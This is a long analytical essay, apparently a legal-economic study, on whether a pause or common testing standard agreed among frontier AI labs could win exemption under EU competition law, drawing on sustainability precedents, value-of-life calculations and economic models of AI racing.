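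The result depends on how an authority measures the overlap between users and beneficiaries. All 200 million users are among the people at risk, so the overlap is complete as a share of users. But users make up only about 44% of the EU's population and about 2.5% of the world's. The footnote makes sense only if the authority measures the share of beneficiaries who are customers.

Starting from the customers is the better approach. The fourth requirement already limits the labs to the customers' own part of the benefit, so the overlap test does not have to stop them from claiming the rest. It would also be odd to give less weight to users' own safety because the same measure protected their neighbours. A court could still prefer the stricter approach, because *MasterCard* refers to consumers who are "substantially the same".

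### The calculation for users only

If the overlap test is met, the labs can count their users' lives but not other residents'. The assumption of 200 million EU users is rough but not unreasonably high, since OpenAI alone reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. The other assumptions are unchanged: the catastrophe kills 1% of people, each life is worth €3.3 million, and the pause costs customers €10 billion.

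2 million deaths × €3.3 million = €6.6 trillion

€10 billion ÷ €6.6 trillion ≈ 0.15 percentage points

With a rounder figure of €3 million per life, the loss would be €6 trillion and the required reduction about 0.17 points. With either figure, the pause has to lower the risk by more than twice the 0.07 points needed in the calculation for all residents.

If the catastrophe had a 1% probability without the pause, the pause would now have to remove about a seventh of the risk instead of a fifteenth. At a probability of 0.1%, the pause would fail even if it removed the risk entirely, although it could have passed when everyone counted. If the pause only postponed the catastrophe by six months, the catastrophe would have to be about 10% likely for the pause to break even, up from 4.6%.

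More users means more total harm but also more total benefit, so the result depends mainly on the average cost to each user. If a catastrophe would give each user a 1% chance of dying, and a life is valued at €3.3 million, avoiding the catastrophe is worth €33,000 to each user. The required reduction in the probability of catastrophe is therefore the average cost per user divided by €33,000.

| Average cost of the pause to each user | Required reduction in probability |
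|---|---|
| €10 | 0.03 percentage points |
| €50 | 0.15 |
| €500 | 1.5 |
| €2,000 | 6.1 |

A pause is therefore easier to justify in a market with many casual users than in one with a few users who depend heavily on the latest model.

Counting what users would pay to protect others could bring back part of the benefit that the users-only rule excludes. If the average user would pay €10 to protect people who don't use AI, the improvement in the user's own safety only has to be worth the remaining €40, and the required reduction falls to about 0.12 points.

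### Customers who lose by waiting

Business customers would probably suffer the largest losses from a pause. If the next frontier model arrives six months late, a software company that sells a coding tool built on such a model loses sales, and its customers wait longer for a better tool. The benefit may come decades later, if it comes at all. The European Commission accepts such a delay in paragraph 591, but requires a larger benefit to make up for it.

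If an authority puts everyone who uses a frontier model in one market, *Asnef-Equifax* allows the gains of casual users to offset the company's losses. If it treats coding agents as a separate market, the labs would probably have to show a sufficient benefit to the customers in that market, which the table suggests could be difficult. Their best argument would then rely on the passage in *MasterCard* about connected markets. Unlike the shops in that case, businesses that buy coding agents gain something, because a cyberattack or a pandemic would hurt them too. The labs could ask the authority to add the gains of chatbot users, many of whom work for those businesses.

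People who use a chatbot without paying should count as consumers. The Commission's 2004 guidelines on the exemption refer to direct and indirect "users" of a product, not just to buyers, and EU competition law already accepts that free services can form a market. The labs would want free users to count, because these users often can use only older or limited models and so lose less during a pause, but gain as much safety as anyone else. If an authority left them out, the average loss per user would rise.

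Indirect customers could enlarge the group further. A patient whose hospital summarises records with a frontier model is arguably an indirect user of it, as is a customer whose bank uses one to answer questions. As more businesses adopt these models, nearly all residents may become direct or indirect users. But the labs would need to show a real link to the product. A business that once asked a chatbot about invoices does not plausibly make its customers consumers of frontier AI.

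### People who are not customers

The rule works badly for safety measures that mainly protect people who don't use the product. For example, the labs might agree not to release tools that can clone a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio, because criminals use them to impersonate relatives and ask for money. If most of the victims were elderly people who had never used a chatbot, the benefit to the labs' customers might be too small to make up for the loss of a popular feature. The labs would have to rely on how much customers would pay to protect their grandparents, which may be a fairly large amount.

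Benefits to people outside the EU, like those to the cotton farmers' neighbours, would not count in their own right. If a safeguard prevented a pandemic that would have killed people mostly in countries with weak health systems, EU customers would receive only a small part of the benefit. The Commission would count the rest only to the extent that those customers were willing to pay for it. Even if everyone in the world faced the same danger, the calculation would include only about one in forty of them.

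Future generations are harder to count as consumers. Many people who worry about human extinction care most about the people who would never be born, who could outnumber everyone now alive. The European Commission mentions benefits to future generations several times, but a footnote to paragraph 587 limits future benefits to those that will go to consumers in the relevant market. Someone born in 2060 might buy an AI model in 2080, and could perhaps count as a future customer. But at a 3% discount rate, a benefit in a hundred years is worth about 5% of the same benefit today. For most purposes, future people count only if present customers would pay to protect them.

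An authority would therefore give a claim based on preventing extinction little extra weight for preserving humanity's future. It would treat extinction much like any other event that killed all of the labs' customers.

### Whether society's whole benefit should count

Many lawyers wanted the Commission to go further in 2023. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the horizontal guidelines* (2023) reports that critics found the draft too cautious, but the Commission kept its position on benefits outside the relevant market. Colangelo (2024) similarly concludes that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional stance while considering broader forms of benefit. Bellis (2023) praises the new chapter but criticises the Commission's suspicion of agreements that may raise prices for users. According to Conventus Law, the Commission believes it has gone as far as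 the legal framework permits and has no authority to count benefits to consumers outside the relevant market.

In January 2021, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) proposed a more generous rule in the second draft of its guidelines on sustainability agreements. For certain agreements that reduced environmental damage, it would have counted the benefit to society as a whole. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* contrasts this draft with the Commission's insistence on full compensation for customers in the relevant market. The ACM reasoned that buyers' demand helps create the damage, so it can be fair for them to bear some of the cost of preventing it, especially as they also benefit from the result.

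Simon Holmes, a member of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, made a related argument in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law* (2020). The Treaty requires that consumers receive a "fair" share, but it does not state that fairness means full compensation or that only buyers in the relevant market matter. Under his approach, an authority could accept a small loss to customers if society gains a great deal.

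This reasoning fits AI fairly well. Subscriptions help pay for the next training run, so customers contribute to the risk roughly as drivers contribute to pollution. But someone who uses a chatbot to write letters contributes very little and can't tell how dangerous the next model will be. The Dutch draft would also have been hard to apply directly. It covered environmental damage and required the agreement to help meet an official standard or a concrete policy goal. The EU has targets for greenhouse gas emissions but none for the acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe.

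Defenders of the strict reading reply that buyers should not have to pay for other people's gains. Parliaments can spread the cost of public safety through taxes and compensate those who lose most. A group of companies can do neither, and a pause would impose the cost on their customers without asking them. Loozen similarly argues that legislators, not companies, should pursue public interests. Requiring compensation also protects customers from an agreement that raises profits but offers the public only a small benefit. Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Leonard Treuren warn in *Green Antitrust* (2021) that companies could use sustainability as a cover for a cartel if authorities relaxed the rules.

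The labs should plan for the strict reading. *MasterCard* supports it at least in part, and the Commission has confirmed it after a long public debate. *Compagnie Générale Maritime* and the word "fair" leave room to argue against it in court, but the labs would be reckless to stop training based on that argument alone.

If a catastrophe would strike everyone, the choice of reading changes the outcome only when the pause lowers the risk by between 0.07 and 0.15 points. That range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the death toll, which can change the required reduction tenfold. The dispute matters much more for agreements that protect particular groups of outsiders, such as victims of voice-cloning fraud, because the customers' own part of the benefit may then be close to zero.

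## What the sustainability cases offer as a model

The AI industry offers no precedent for weighing the benefits of an AI pause against its drawbacks. The closest precedents are three agreements in which competitors planned to phase out inefficient washing machines, old coal plants and fast-growing chickens, all of which were cheap but harmful. The Commission exempted the washing machine agreement. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) objected to the other two because customers would have paid more than the benefits were worth to them.

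### Washing machines

In 1997, members of CECED, an association of European household appliance makers, agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines. On the EU energy label's scale of A to G, they would drop grades E, F and G by the end of that year and most of grade D two years later. With the manufacturers that joined afterwards, the parties supplied about 95% of the market. The European Commission exempted the agreement until the end of 2001 in its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000, Spanish text).

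The Commission found a restriction by object because the manufacturers could no longer compete by selling cheap, inefficient machines. The agreement removed 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, though the affected grades made up only 10% to 11% of sales in 1997. Bringing a machine up to grade C cost the manufacturer between €6.30 and €60.

Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. The Commission also counted the benefit of less pollution from power stations, using the association's estimates of the reductions by 2010:

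| Pollutant | Reduction | Price per tonne | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3.5 million tonnes | €41–61 | €144–214 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 tonnes | €4,000–7,000 | €68–119 million |
| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 tonnes | €3,000–5,000 | €18–30 million |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The European Commission concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It added that these environmental results would give users a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers gained nothing.

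That last remark would help labs less than it seems, because the buyers did gain and the Commission didn't need the point to reach its decision. Between 77% and 96% of households in the member states owned a washing machine, so the customers and the people breathing the cleaner air were mostly the same. For frontier models, the assumed share of users is only about 44%.

The Commission has also since moved away from the remark. European Law Blog's *Sustainable Competition law; Competition Law Kills Coal Closure Plan, Or Does It?* (2013) notes that the Commission's 2001 guidelines cited CECED as an acceptable environmental agreement, while the 2011 version dropped the environmental chapter and presented CECED as a standards case. Sustainability got its own chapter again in 2023, but the Commission now expects the benefits to compensate customers in the relevant market.

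Two smaller findings are more directly useful. The European Commission found that the manufacturers did not restrict competition by sending their sales figures to an independent notary, who gave competitors only the totals. Labs could share incident data under Agreement A in much the same way. Members had also felt bound by the spirit of the agreement since 1996, while they were still negotiating it, and the Commission treated this as an agreement or at least a concerted practice. Labs that began to slow down during talks about a pause could therefore already be within Article 101.

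### Coal plants

In September 2013, Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed a national energy pact. As part of it, four electricity producers planned to close five coal plants from the 1980s, with about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The industry association asked the Dutch competition authority (ACM) whether the plan was lawful. ACM replied informally in *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*.

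The ACM expected the closures to raise wholesale electricity prices by about 0.9% between 2016 and 2021, which would cost users €75 million a year. It valued the cleaner air at about €30 million a year:

| Pollutant | Annual reduction | Price per kilogram | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
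| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The first two prices are what the Netherlands would otherwise have spent to stay below its national emission ceilings. Fine particles had no ceiling, so the ACM used an estimate of the damage they do, mainly to health and life expectancy. Over six years the benefits came to €180 million and the costs to €450 million. The ACM counted nothing after 2021 because it expected the owners to close the plants by then anyway.

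The closures would also have cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year, but the ACM gave this almost no value. Under the EU's emissions trading system, the producers' unused allowances would have gone to other companies, which could then emit more. Economists call this the waterbed effect. It decided the case, because at the prices the Commission had used for washing machines, before emissions trading existed, the carbon dioxide reduction would have been worth €193 million to €287 million a year, several times the cost to electricity users.

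AI agreements could have a waterbed effect too. If the parties to Agreement D need fewer chips, a developer not bound by the cap can buy them more cheaply and train the model that the parties gave up. During a pause, researchers might move to a lab that is still training. The labs would have to show that total risk falls, which is harder than showing that their own models become less dangerous.

The ACM also refused to count offshore wind farms that the producers said they would build only if the closures went ahead, because it thought the link was too indirect. It held that, since the producers had the burden of proof, margins of error in the forecasts could not count in their favour.

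Henk Don, a member of the ACM's board, defended the opinion in a newspaper article, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He explained that the authority had not judged whether the closures were good for society. A broader assessment can weigh benefits to others against the harm to buyers, but he considered that a political decision for the government. The strict conditions are meant to stop producers from choosing a public interest for themselves and harming their customers in its name.

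This position is coherent, but it has the uncomfortable result that the ACM left out any early deaths abroad. European Law Blog noted that south-westerly winds carry Dutch particles to Germany and Denmark, where they probably also cause early deaths. An association of large energy users had also signed the pact, so it had apparently accepted the cost. Labs could seek similar support for a pause from their biggest customers, though such support wasn't enough to save the coal agreement.

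The plants closed anyway, after the Dutch government set efficiency requirements that they could not meet. Noviello and Tey's master's thesis, *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market* (2021), compared electricity prices before and after the closures, reassessed the benefits, and concluded that the ACM was probably wrong to oppose the agreement. Even if that conclusion is right, the companies could not have proved it in 2013, and labs would have to defend a pause on similarly incomplete evidence.

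### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Dutch poultry suppliers and supermarkets planned to replace all ordinary supermarket chicken with the "Chicken of Tomorrow", which would be raised in slightly better conditions. The birds would live 45 days instead of 40, be kept 19 to a square metre instead of 21, and have more hours of darkness. Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, so anyone who wanted the cheaper kind would have had few places to find it.

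According to *Valuing Sustainability?* (van der Veer, 2015), the ACM surveyed more than 1,600 consumers using conjoint analysis. Respondents choose between products that differ in price and several other features, and economists infer from these choices what each feature is worth to them. Consumers would pay an extra 82 cents per kilo for the improvements, mostly for animal welfare, but the improvements cost €1.46 per kilo. The ACM assumed that producers would pass on the whole cost, which left consumers 64 cents per kilo worse off.

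ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* stressed that consumers were willing to pay for better animal welfare, but not for this package of measures. ACM thus accepted that concern for others can count as a consumer benefit, and the Commission took the same view in 2023.

The campaign group Natuur & Milieu commissioned another survey after the ACM's opinion, with a rather different result. NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reported that 65% of Dutch people supported the agreement. Respondents did not have to choose between products at stated prices, so the result is weak evidence of whether the agreement was worth €1.46. But they were also judging a rule for everyone, whereas the ACM's respondents were choosing chicken for themselves. Someone can sincerely support a common rule and still buy the cheap chicken while it's available.

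The ACM also doubted that supermarkets needed to act together, since they already sold more expensive welfare-friendly chicken. Van der Veer was not convinced, because those were niche products and the first supermarket to drop its cheapest chicken might have lost many customers. He also worried that a test based on willingness to pay would favour causes that consumers already know about. That is a serious limitation for AI, because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, but most have no idea how well a lab protects its models from theft.

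Later evidence was more favorable to the ACM. In September 2020, Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *ACM* reported on a follow-up study in which the authority found that supermarket chicken had surpassed the planned standard without the agreement. According to the ACM, the market share of chicken with an independent welfare label nearly doubled between 2014 and 2018, and the fastest-growing breeds had almost disappeared. Published test results might similarly push labs to compete on safety, at least where customers can understand the results and care about them.

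Economists can also check a chicken survey against what people buy. *Estimation of (Consumer) Sustainability Benefits from Horizontal Agreements* (Bartels, Inderst and Wentzien, 2024) compared the survey estimates with household records of meat purchases. Labs could do the same for a safer subscription, but not for a pause, because a pause has never been on sale and there are no purchase records to compare.

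### The soft safe harbour and Agreement B

Companies can avoid this kind of calculation if their agreement doesn't restrict competition. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission set out a soft safe harbour for sustainability standards. A standard that meets six conditions is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition, so the companies should not need the exemption.

Of the four sample agreements, only B, the common minimum of testing, is a realistic candidate. A sets no standard, and C and D limit output. B would have to meet all of the following conditions:

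1. The companies develop the standard transparently, and all interested competitors can take part. The labs would have to let smaller and foreign developers help choose the tests. A standard that a few large labs drafted in private would fail.
2. Companies that stay out have no direct or indirect obligation to comply. The labs therefore could not ask cloud providers to refuse untested models. The Commission regards an agreement to put pressure on outside competitors to withdraw non-compliant products as a restriction by object.
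3. The companies may bind themselves to the standard, but each remains free to apply a higher one. B already allows this.
4. They exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard requires. Evaluators would have to keep each lab's results and planned release dates from the others. The labs should write this into B.
5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including companies that want to adopt the standard later. This is awkward for AI, because the labs can't safely publish every test. Questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves, and developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen. Evaluators would have to offer newcomers the same tests in confidence and on the same terms.
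6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies' combined share is at most 20% of every affected market. Most of the frontier labs together would almost certainly exceed 20%, so B depends on price and quality.

Testing should have little effect on price. If a round of tests cost €10 million and the model earned €2 billion, the tests would add only 0.5% to the price even if customers bore the full cost. The effect on quality is less certain. A few days of testing would hardly matter, but customers would lose something if the wait for an evaluator delayed every new model by three months.

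B can probably meet all six conditions if the labs open up the drafting, keep results confidential and make sure there are enough evaluators. A pass mark would make the sixth condition harder to meet, because it could keep a more capable model off the market for a long time. Missing a condition would not create a presumption against B, but an authority would examine its actual effects. The European Commission can intervene even inside the safe harbour if a standard appreciably restricts competition.

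Labs might try to use one point in the same guidelines to defend C. If companies can show that their agreement genuinely pursues a sustainability objective, and this raises a reasonable doubt about whether its object is anti-competitive, the authority has to assess its effects. A monitoring system counts as evidence of a genuine objective. However, the European Commission excludes agreements that disguise a limit on output or innovation. The labs could reply that a pause limits innovation openly, but I doubt any authority would accept such a literal reading after *BIDS*.

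### Whether AI safety is sustainable development

The safe harbour applies only to sustainability standards, so labs can use it for B only if AI safety counts as sustainability. The Commission's definition is broad and covers the needs of future generations, so it could include AI safety. Tests of cyberattack capabilities fit the definition more easily than tests of whether a model might escape control.

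An authority might still resist. If preventing any serious harm to future people were enough, arms manufacturers and banks could call almost any joint precaution a sustainability standard. The Commission's list of objectives also includes encouraging innovation, which fits badly with agreements to slow it down. The labs have a good argument for B, but they should not depend on it.

Under the guidelines' separate chapter on ordinary technical standards, a standard will normally not restrict competition if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, access is fair and nobody is obliged to comply. Constantin therefore goes slightly too far in writing that the only soft safe harbour Europe has created for competitors' standards is the one for sustainability. The requirement that nobody be obliged to comply matters most for B, in which the labs bind themselves to run the tests. They could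 make the tests voluntary and award a label to models that had undergone them, but a lab in a hurry could then skip the tests.

If AI safety isn't sustainability, the labs can also defend the binding version of B on its actual effects. They lose a convenient checklist and perhaps easier access to the Commission's guidance on new sustainability agreements. They can still argue that the agreement has collective benefits, because the Commission bases that argument partly on general case law such as *MasterCard*, which doesn't concern the environment.

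### Laws that relax the consumer condition

For some agreements, legislators have removed the obstacle that the Dutch coal producers could not overcome. Article 210a of the EU's agricultural markets regulation, in force since December 2021, places certain agreements involving farmers outside the prohibition. The agreement must apply a standard higher than EU or national law requires, and any restriction must be indispensable to achieving that standard. The standard must protect the environment, reduce pesticide use or antimicrobial resistance, or improve animal health and welfare.

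Farmers who make a sustainability agreement don't have to show that consumers receive a fair share of its benefits. The Chicken of Tomorrow agreement might therefore be allowed today, provided farmers took part and its standard exceeded the legal minimum. The authorities can still stop an agreement that would exclude competition.

Since December 2023, farmers have also been able to ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months. In July 2025 it gave a favourable one on a plan by wine producers in Occitanie, in southern France, to agree guide prices for wine made to environmental standards. Under the ordinary rules, discussing prices in this way would expose competitors to serious penalties.

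Austria chose a narrower solution. Since September 2021, its Cartel Act has treated consumers as receiving a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. Companies must still prove an efficiency gain, include only indispensable restrictions and leave enough competition. The rule covers only ecological benefits, so agreements on working conditions or AI safety would not qualify.

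A similar clause for AI could treat consumers as receiving a fair share if an agreement substantially reduced a serious risk to public safety. This would remove the dispute about whether benefits to people who aren't customers count, but labs would still have to prove that the pause lowers the risk. The clause would have to be in EU law, because national law cannot permit what Article 101 prohibits.

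Even the EU legislature might not be able to copy Article 210a for AI. Article 42 of the Treaty lets it decide how far the competition rules apply to farming, but the Treaty has no equivalent for software. Article 103 allows detailed rules for other industries, but it's doubtful that such rules could waive a condition that the Treaty itself imposes. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring the pause directly.

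### The dispute over green agreements

Some economists think these relaxations are a mistake because companies that stop competing will do less for the environment. Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel model this in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017). In their model, companies first invest in sustainability and then choose their output or prices. Customers value sustainable products, so each company invests partly to win customers from the others. If the companies agree on how much to invest, they lose that incentive, so they invest less and consumers are worse off.

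In the model, companies that coordinate output or prices but still compete on sustainability invest more in it, because each customer they win is more profitable. Consumers can even gain overall when the products are close substitutes and improving sustainability is cheap enough. A pause might have a similar effect if labs that couldn't compete on new capabilities competed harder on safety. In the washing machine case, the European Commission likewise thought that limiting competition on energy use might increase competition on other features, including price.

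Schinkel and Lukáš Tóth raised a second problem in *Compensatory Public Good Provision by a Private Cartel* (2019). Suppose an agreement raises a price by €10. The companies must provide ten units of cleaner air to compensate customers who value each unit at €1, but only five if customers value each unit at €2. So the more people care about clean air, the less of it the companies have to provide, and they have no reason to provide more than the minimum. Labs could likewise look for the cheapest safety work that would justify a profitable pause.

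Roman Inderst, an economist, and Stefan Thomas, a competition lawyer, are more optimistic. They argue that authorities can measure sustainability benefits and take them into account without abandoning the consumer test. They propose, among other things, measuring "reflective" willingness to pay, which is what consumers would pay once they had information about the consequences and time to think. This suits AI because consumers' first answers may depend on films they have seen. But experts disagree so widely about catastrophic risk that whoever wrote the information for consumers would have a large influence on their answers.

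An agreement can also change consumers' preferences. In a paper that uses the ACM's chicken data, Inderst argues that an agreement can shift social norms and so raise what all consumers are willing to pay for sustainable products. A survey taken beforehand would then underestimate the benefit. Labs could make this argument for B, since customers might come to expect independent testing. But an authority would want some evidence for the shift, because any company could claim that its customers will come to value its agreement.

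I think Schinkel's warning is more persuasive where customers already reward safety. Labs compete to stop their products leaking confidential data, and an agreement on how much to spend on that would probably lead them to spend less, much as the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue weakened their incentive to build cleaner cars. Few customers choose a chatbot because it is less likely to help cause a pandemic, so an agreement to reduce that risk would remove less competition. The second problem remains even in that case. An authority should ask what the labs would actually do during a pause, and not accept the smallest benefit that would offset the agreement's harm.

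### Where the analogy fails

In both pollution cases, the authority could estimate the benefit by multiplying a quantity by a price. Catastrophic AI risk has no comparable unit. A standard value per life puts a price on the deaths, but the labs would still need to know how many deaths a pause prevents on average, and nobody has measured that.

The causal chain is also much better understood for pollution than for AI risk. An efficient washing machine uses less electricity, so power stations burn less fuel and less sulphur dioxide reaches the air. Engineers can check each step, and a million such machines save about a million times as much electricity as one. No one knows whether a twelve-month pause in AI development would reduce risk twice as much as a six-month pause, or whether a compute cap half as high would be twice as safe.

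The washing machine agreement also had a large margin for error. The Commission estimated the benefit to society at more than seven times the cost, so the agreement would still have broken even if the true benefit had been a seventh of the estimate. In the users-only calculation, the six-month pause breaks even at a reduction in risk of about 0.15 percentage points, so a sevenfold margin would require a reduction of slightly more than one point. If the original risk was 1%, even a pause that eliminated it would not provide that margin. Estimates of AI risk are also far less certain than those for electricity use.

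Some AI harms, such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, are closer to pollution because they happen often enough for insurers to price them. Labs could compare losses before and after fixing a weakness that one of them had reported, and could use the washing machine method almost unchanged to defend sharing incident reports under A. To apply the method to the rare catastrophes that are the main reason for C and D, they would first have to find something to count.

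## Whether the labs must act jointly: indispensability

Even if the labs could quantify a benefit, they would have to show that they needed an agreement to achieve it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without one, and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks. A competition authority could reasonably ask why either company needs its competitors to pause or postpone too.

### The two-step test

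The Commission's 2004 guidelines divide the third condition of Article 101(3) into two steps. The agreement as a whole must be reasonably necessary for the benefit, and so must each restriction in it. An agreement to pause could pass the first step but fail the second if the pause lasted longer than the safety work.

At the first step, companies must show that they had no other economically practicable and less restrictive way to achieve the benefit. They don't have to rule out every theoretical alternative, and the Commission says it will not second-guess their business judgement. It intervenes only where it is reasonably clear that a realistic alternative exists. The companies must then explain why that alternative would work significantly less well. In one of the Commission's examples, two manufacturers combine their production technologies in a joint venture. The joint venture passes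 because the manufacturers would have lost the savings from running both technologies together if they had only licensed them to each other.

Another example shows how a single restriction can fail the indispensability test. A soft drinks producer with 40% of the market requires customers to buy only from it for five years, so that it can plan production. Better planning is a real benefit, but the producer could get it by offering discounts on advance orders.

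The test becomes stricter as the restriction becomes more severe, and the Commission thinks hardcore restrictions are unlikely to pass. C and D would therefore face the strictest version. The labs can also cite the Commission's statement that a restriction may be necessary to align the parties' incentives.

The Commission asks whether the parties achieve more with the restriction than without it, so labs should not argue that they would have refused to sign a milder agreement.

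### First-mover disadvantage and existing legal duties

In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission starts from the principle that each company should decide for itself how to become more sustainable. If customers want a sustainable product, companies can profit from offering it, so cooperation is generally unnecessary unless it is quicker or cheaper than acting alone.

A survey showing that customers would pay for safety helps the labs prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. But it also weakens the case for indispensability, because it suggests that a lab could slow down alone and charge for the added safety. The labs could avoid this problem by asking customers whether they would accept a delay if every lab waited, and whether they would stay with a lab that waited alone. The answers would support a joint pause only if customers said yes to the first question and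 no to the second.

The Commission accepts that companies may sometimes need an agreement to overcome a first-mover disadvantage. In its example, a company pays to teach consumers about a new sustainable product, and competitors then sell their own versions without sharing the cost. A lab that pauses alone has a different problem, because it loses customers to rivals that don't pause. The labs can still rely on the same passage, which also covers benefits that markets fail to produce because companies ignore the harm they do to others. But the Commission says the need for cooperation against free-riding lasts for "an initial phase", which fits a temporary pause better than a permanent cap.

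Companies cannot claim that they need an agreement to comply with a law, because the legislator has already decided that each of them must comply individually. They can still cooperate to reach a substantially higher standard than the law requires or, if the law allows it, to reach the legal standard faster or more cheaply. The labs therefore have to know what the AI Act requires of them before they can say what their agreement adds.

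### The race argument

The case for acting jointly has four premises:

1. Safety work takes time, people and computing power that a lab could use to build a more capable model sooner.
2. A lab that slows down alone loses customers, investors or staff to rivals that don't.
3. Because of that loss, no lab will slow down enough by itself, or its doing so will achieve little while the others continue.
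4. If the labs commit themselves jointly, the loss largely disappears and they keep the commitment.

Labs have already begun to make this argument. Google DeepMind and Anthropic say that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could avoid a "race to the bottom", according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

The third premise contains two claims. One is that a lab may be unwilling to pause alone. The other is that a lab that does pause alone may not reduce the risk much, because a competitor will build the same dangerous model a few months later. Evidence that labs do pause alone refutes the first claim but not the second. The second would be enough for the labs, since the legal test is how much benefit the agreement produces, not whether each lab is willing to pause alone.

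Researchers disagree about how strong the pressure to race is. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts every player regardless of who causes it. Each player faces this harm whether it races or waits, so the harm cancels out of the comparison and the fear of coming second decides the player's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that racing is the best strategy whatever the other side does, arguing that people overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.) If that is right, a lab has a selfish reason to slow down alone, which weakens premise 3.

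### A model of early release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows more precisely when competition makes companies release AI too early. In its model, two firms each have a new technology and two periods in which to release it. Either technology may be unsafe. Releasing an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. A firm that waits can spend the first period testing, though its tests may miss the danger. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters. The two firms' risks are correlated, because AI developers build their systems in similar ways and tend to share flaws.

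In the simplest case, testing always finds the danger, so the firms learn nothing from early release that they wouldn't learn from a test. If early release also loses money on average, their joint profit is highest when both wait. Whether they do wait depends on how much a firm gains by releasing first.

Suppose each technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a catastrophe costs the firm responsible ten times what a monopolist earns in one period. Releasing early then loses an average of 0.1 of that profit:

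0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

If the correlation between the firms' risks is 0.5, both technologies are safe with a probability of 85.5%. The gain from going first is that probability multiplied by the market share the first mover keeps above one half. With equal weight on the two periods, the model gives these results:

| Share the first mover keeps | Gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both firms wait |
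| 60% | 0.09 | Both wait or both rush, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 65% | 0.13 | Both firms rush |

A firm that releases early alone bears the whole loss of 0.1, but if both release early, they split the market and each loses 0.05. If the gain from releasing early is 0.09, either both firms wait or both rush. Neither rushes if the other waits, because the gain is less than 0.1, but each rushes if the other does, because the gain is more than 0.05. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both rush, a race driven by the fear of missing out.

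At 60%, each lab only needs a good reason to believe that the other will wait, and a public promise that outsiders can check might be enough. At 65%, each lab does better by rushing whether or not its rival waits, so promises won't hold unless someone can enforce them. To defend a binding pause as indispensable, the labs would have to show that they are in the second situation.

The evidence that labs benefit from releasing first is mixed. Choi and colleagues point out that early releases bring in user data, that labs use their own models to build the next ones, and that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. But customers often switch to whichever lab has the most capable model. If a lab that releases six months late can win its customers back, a lab gains less from going first.

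Competition can also delay release in this model. If tests are unreliable and the firms' risks are closely correlated, each firm prefers to let the other release first and learn from the result. If the danger is great enough, neither firm releases early, with or without an agreement, because the likely liability deters both. So the labs cannot prove that they need an agreement just by showing that their models are very dangerous. Liability may deter less in practice, however, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

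The model has two identical firms that choose when to release a product. It leaves out training and how much each firm spends on making its product safe, so it is more useful for judging a rule about release than for judging C or D.

### A model of the race to AGI

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models AI development instead of release. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put a larger share into speed.

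When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This supports the first two premises of the race argument and gives the labs a decent explanation for building something they call dangerous.

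Another result, less helpful to the labs, is that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. An authority could therefore conclude that a unilateral commitment is a realistic alternative to an agreement. The labs would have to reply that no single lab can make its commitment credible enough, and they can cite a past event as evidence.

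### What the labs did without an agreement

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. In the old policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the new one and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is probably about as close as a company will come to stating premise 3 in writing. Rivals might also not rely on a unilateral commitment, because the company that made it can withdraw it, as Anthropic did here.

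OpenAI's conduct supports the opposite view. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning aimed at deployment (reinforcement learning improves a model through trial and error). *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

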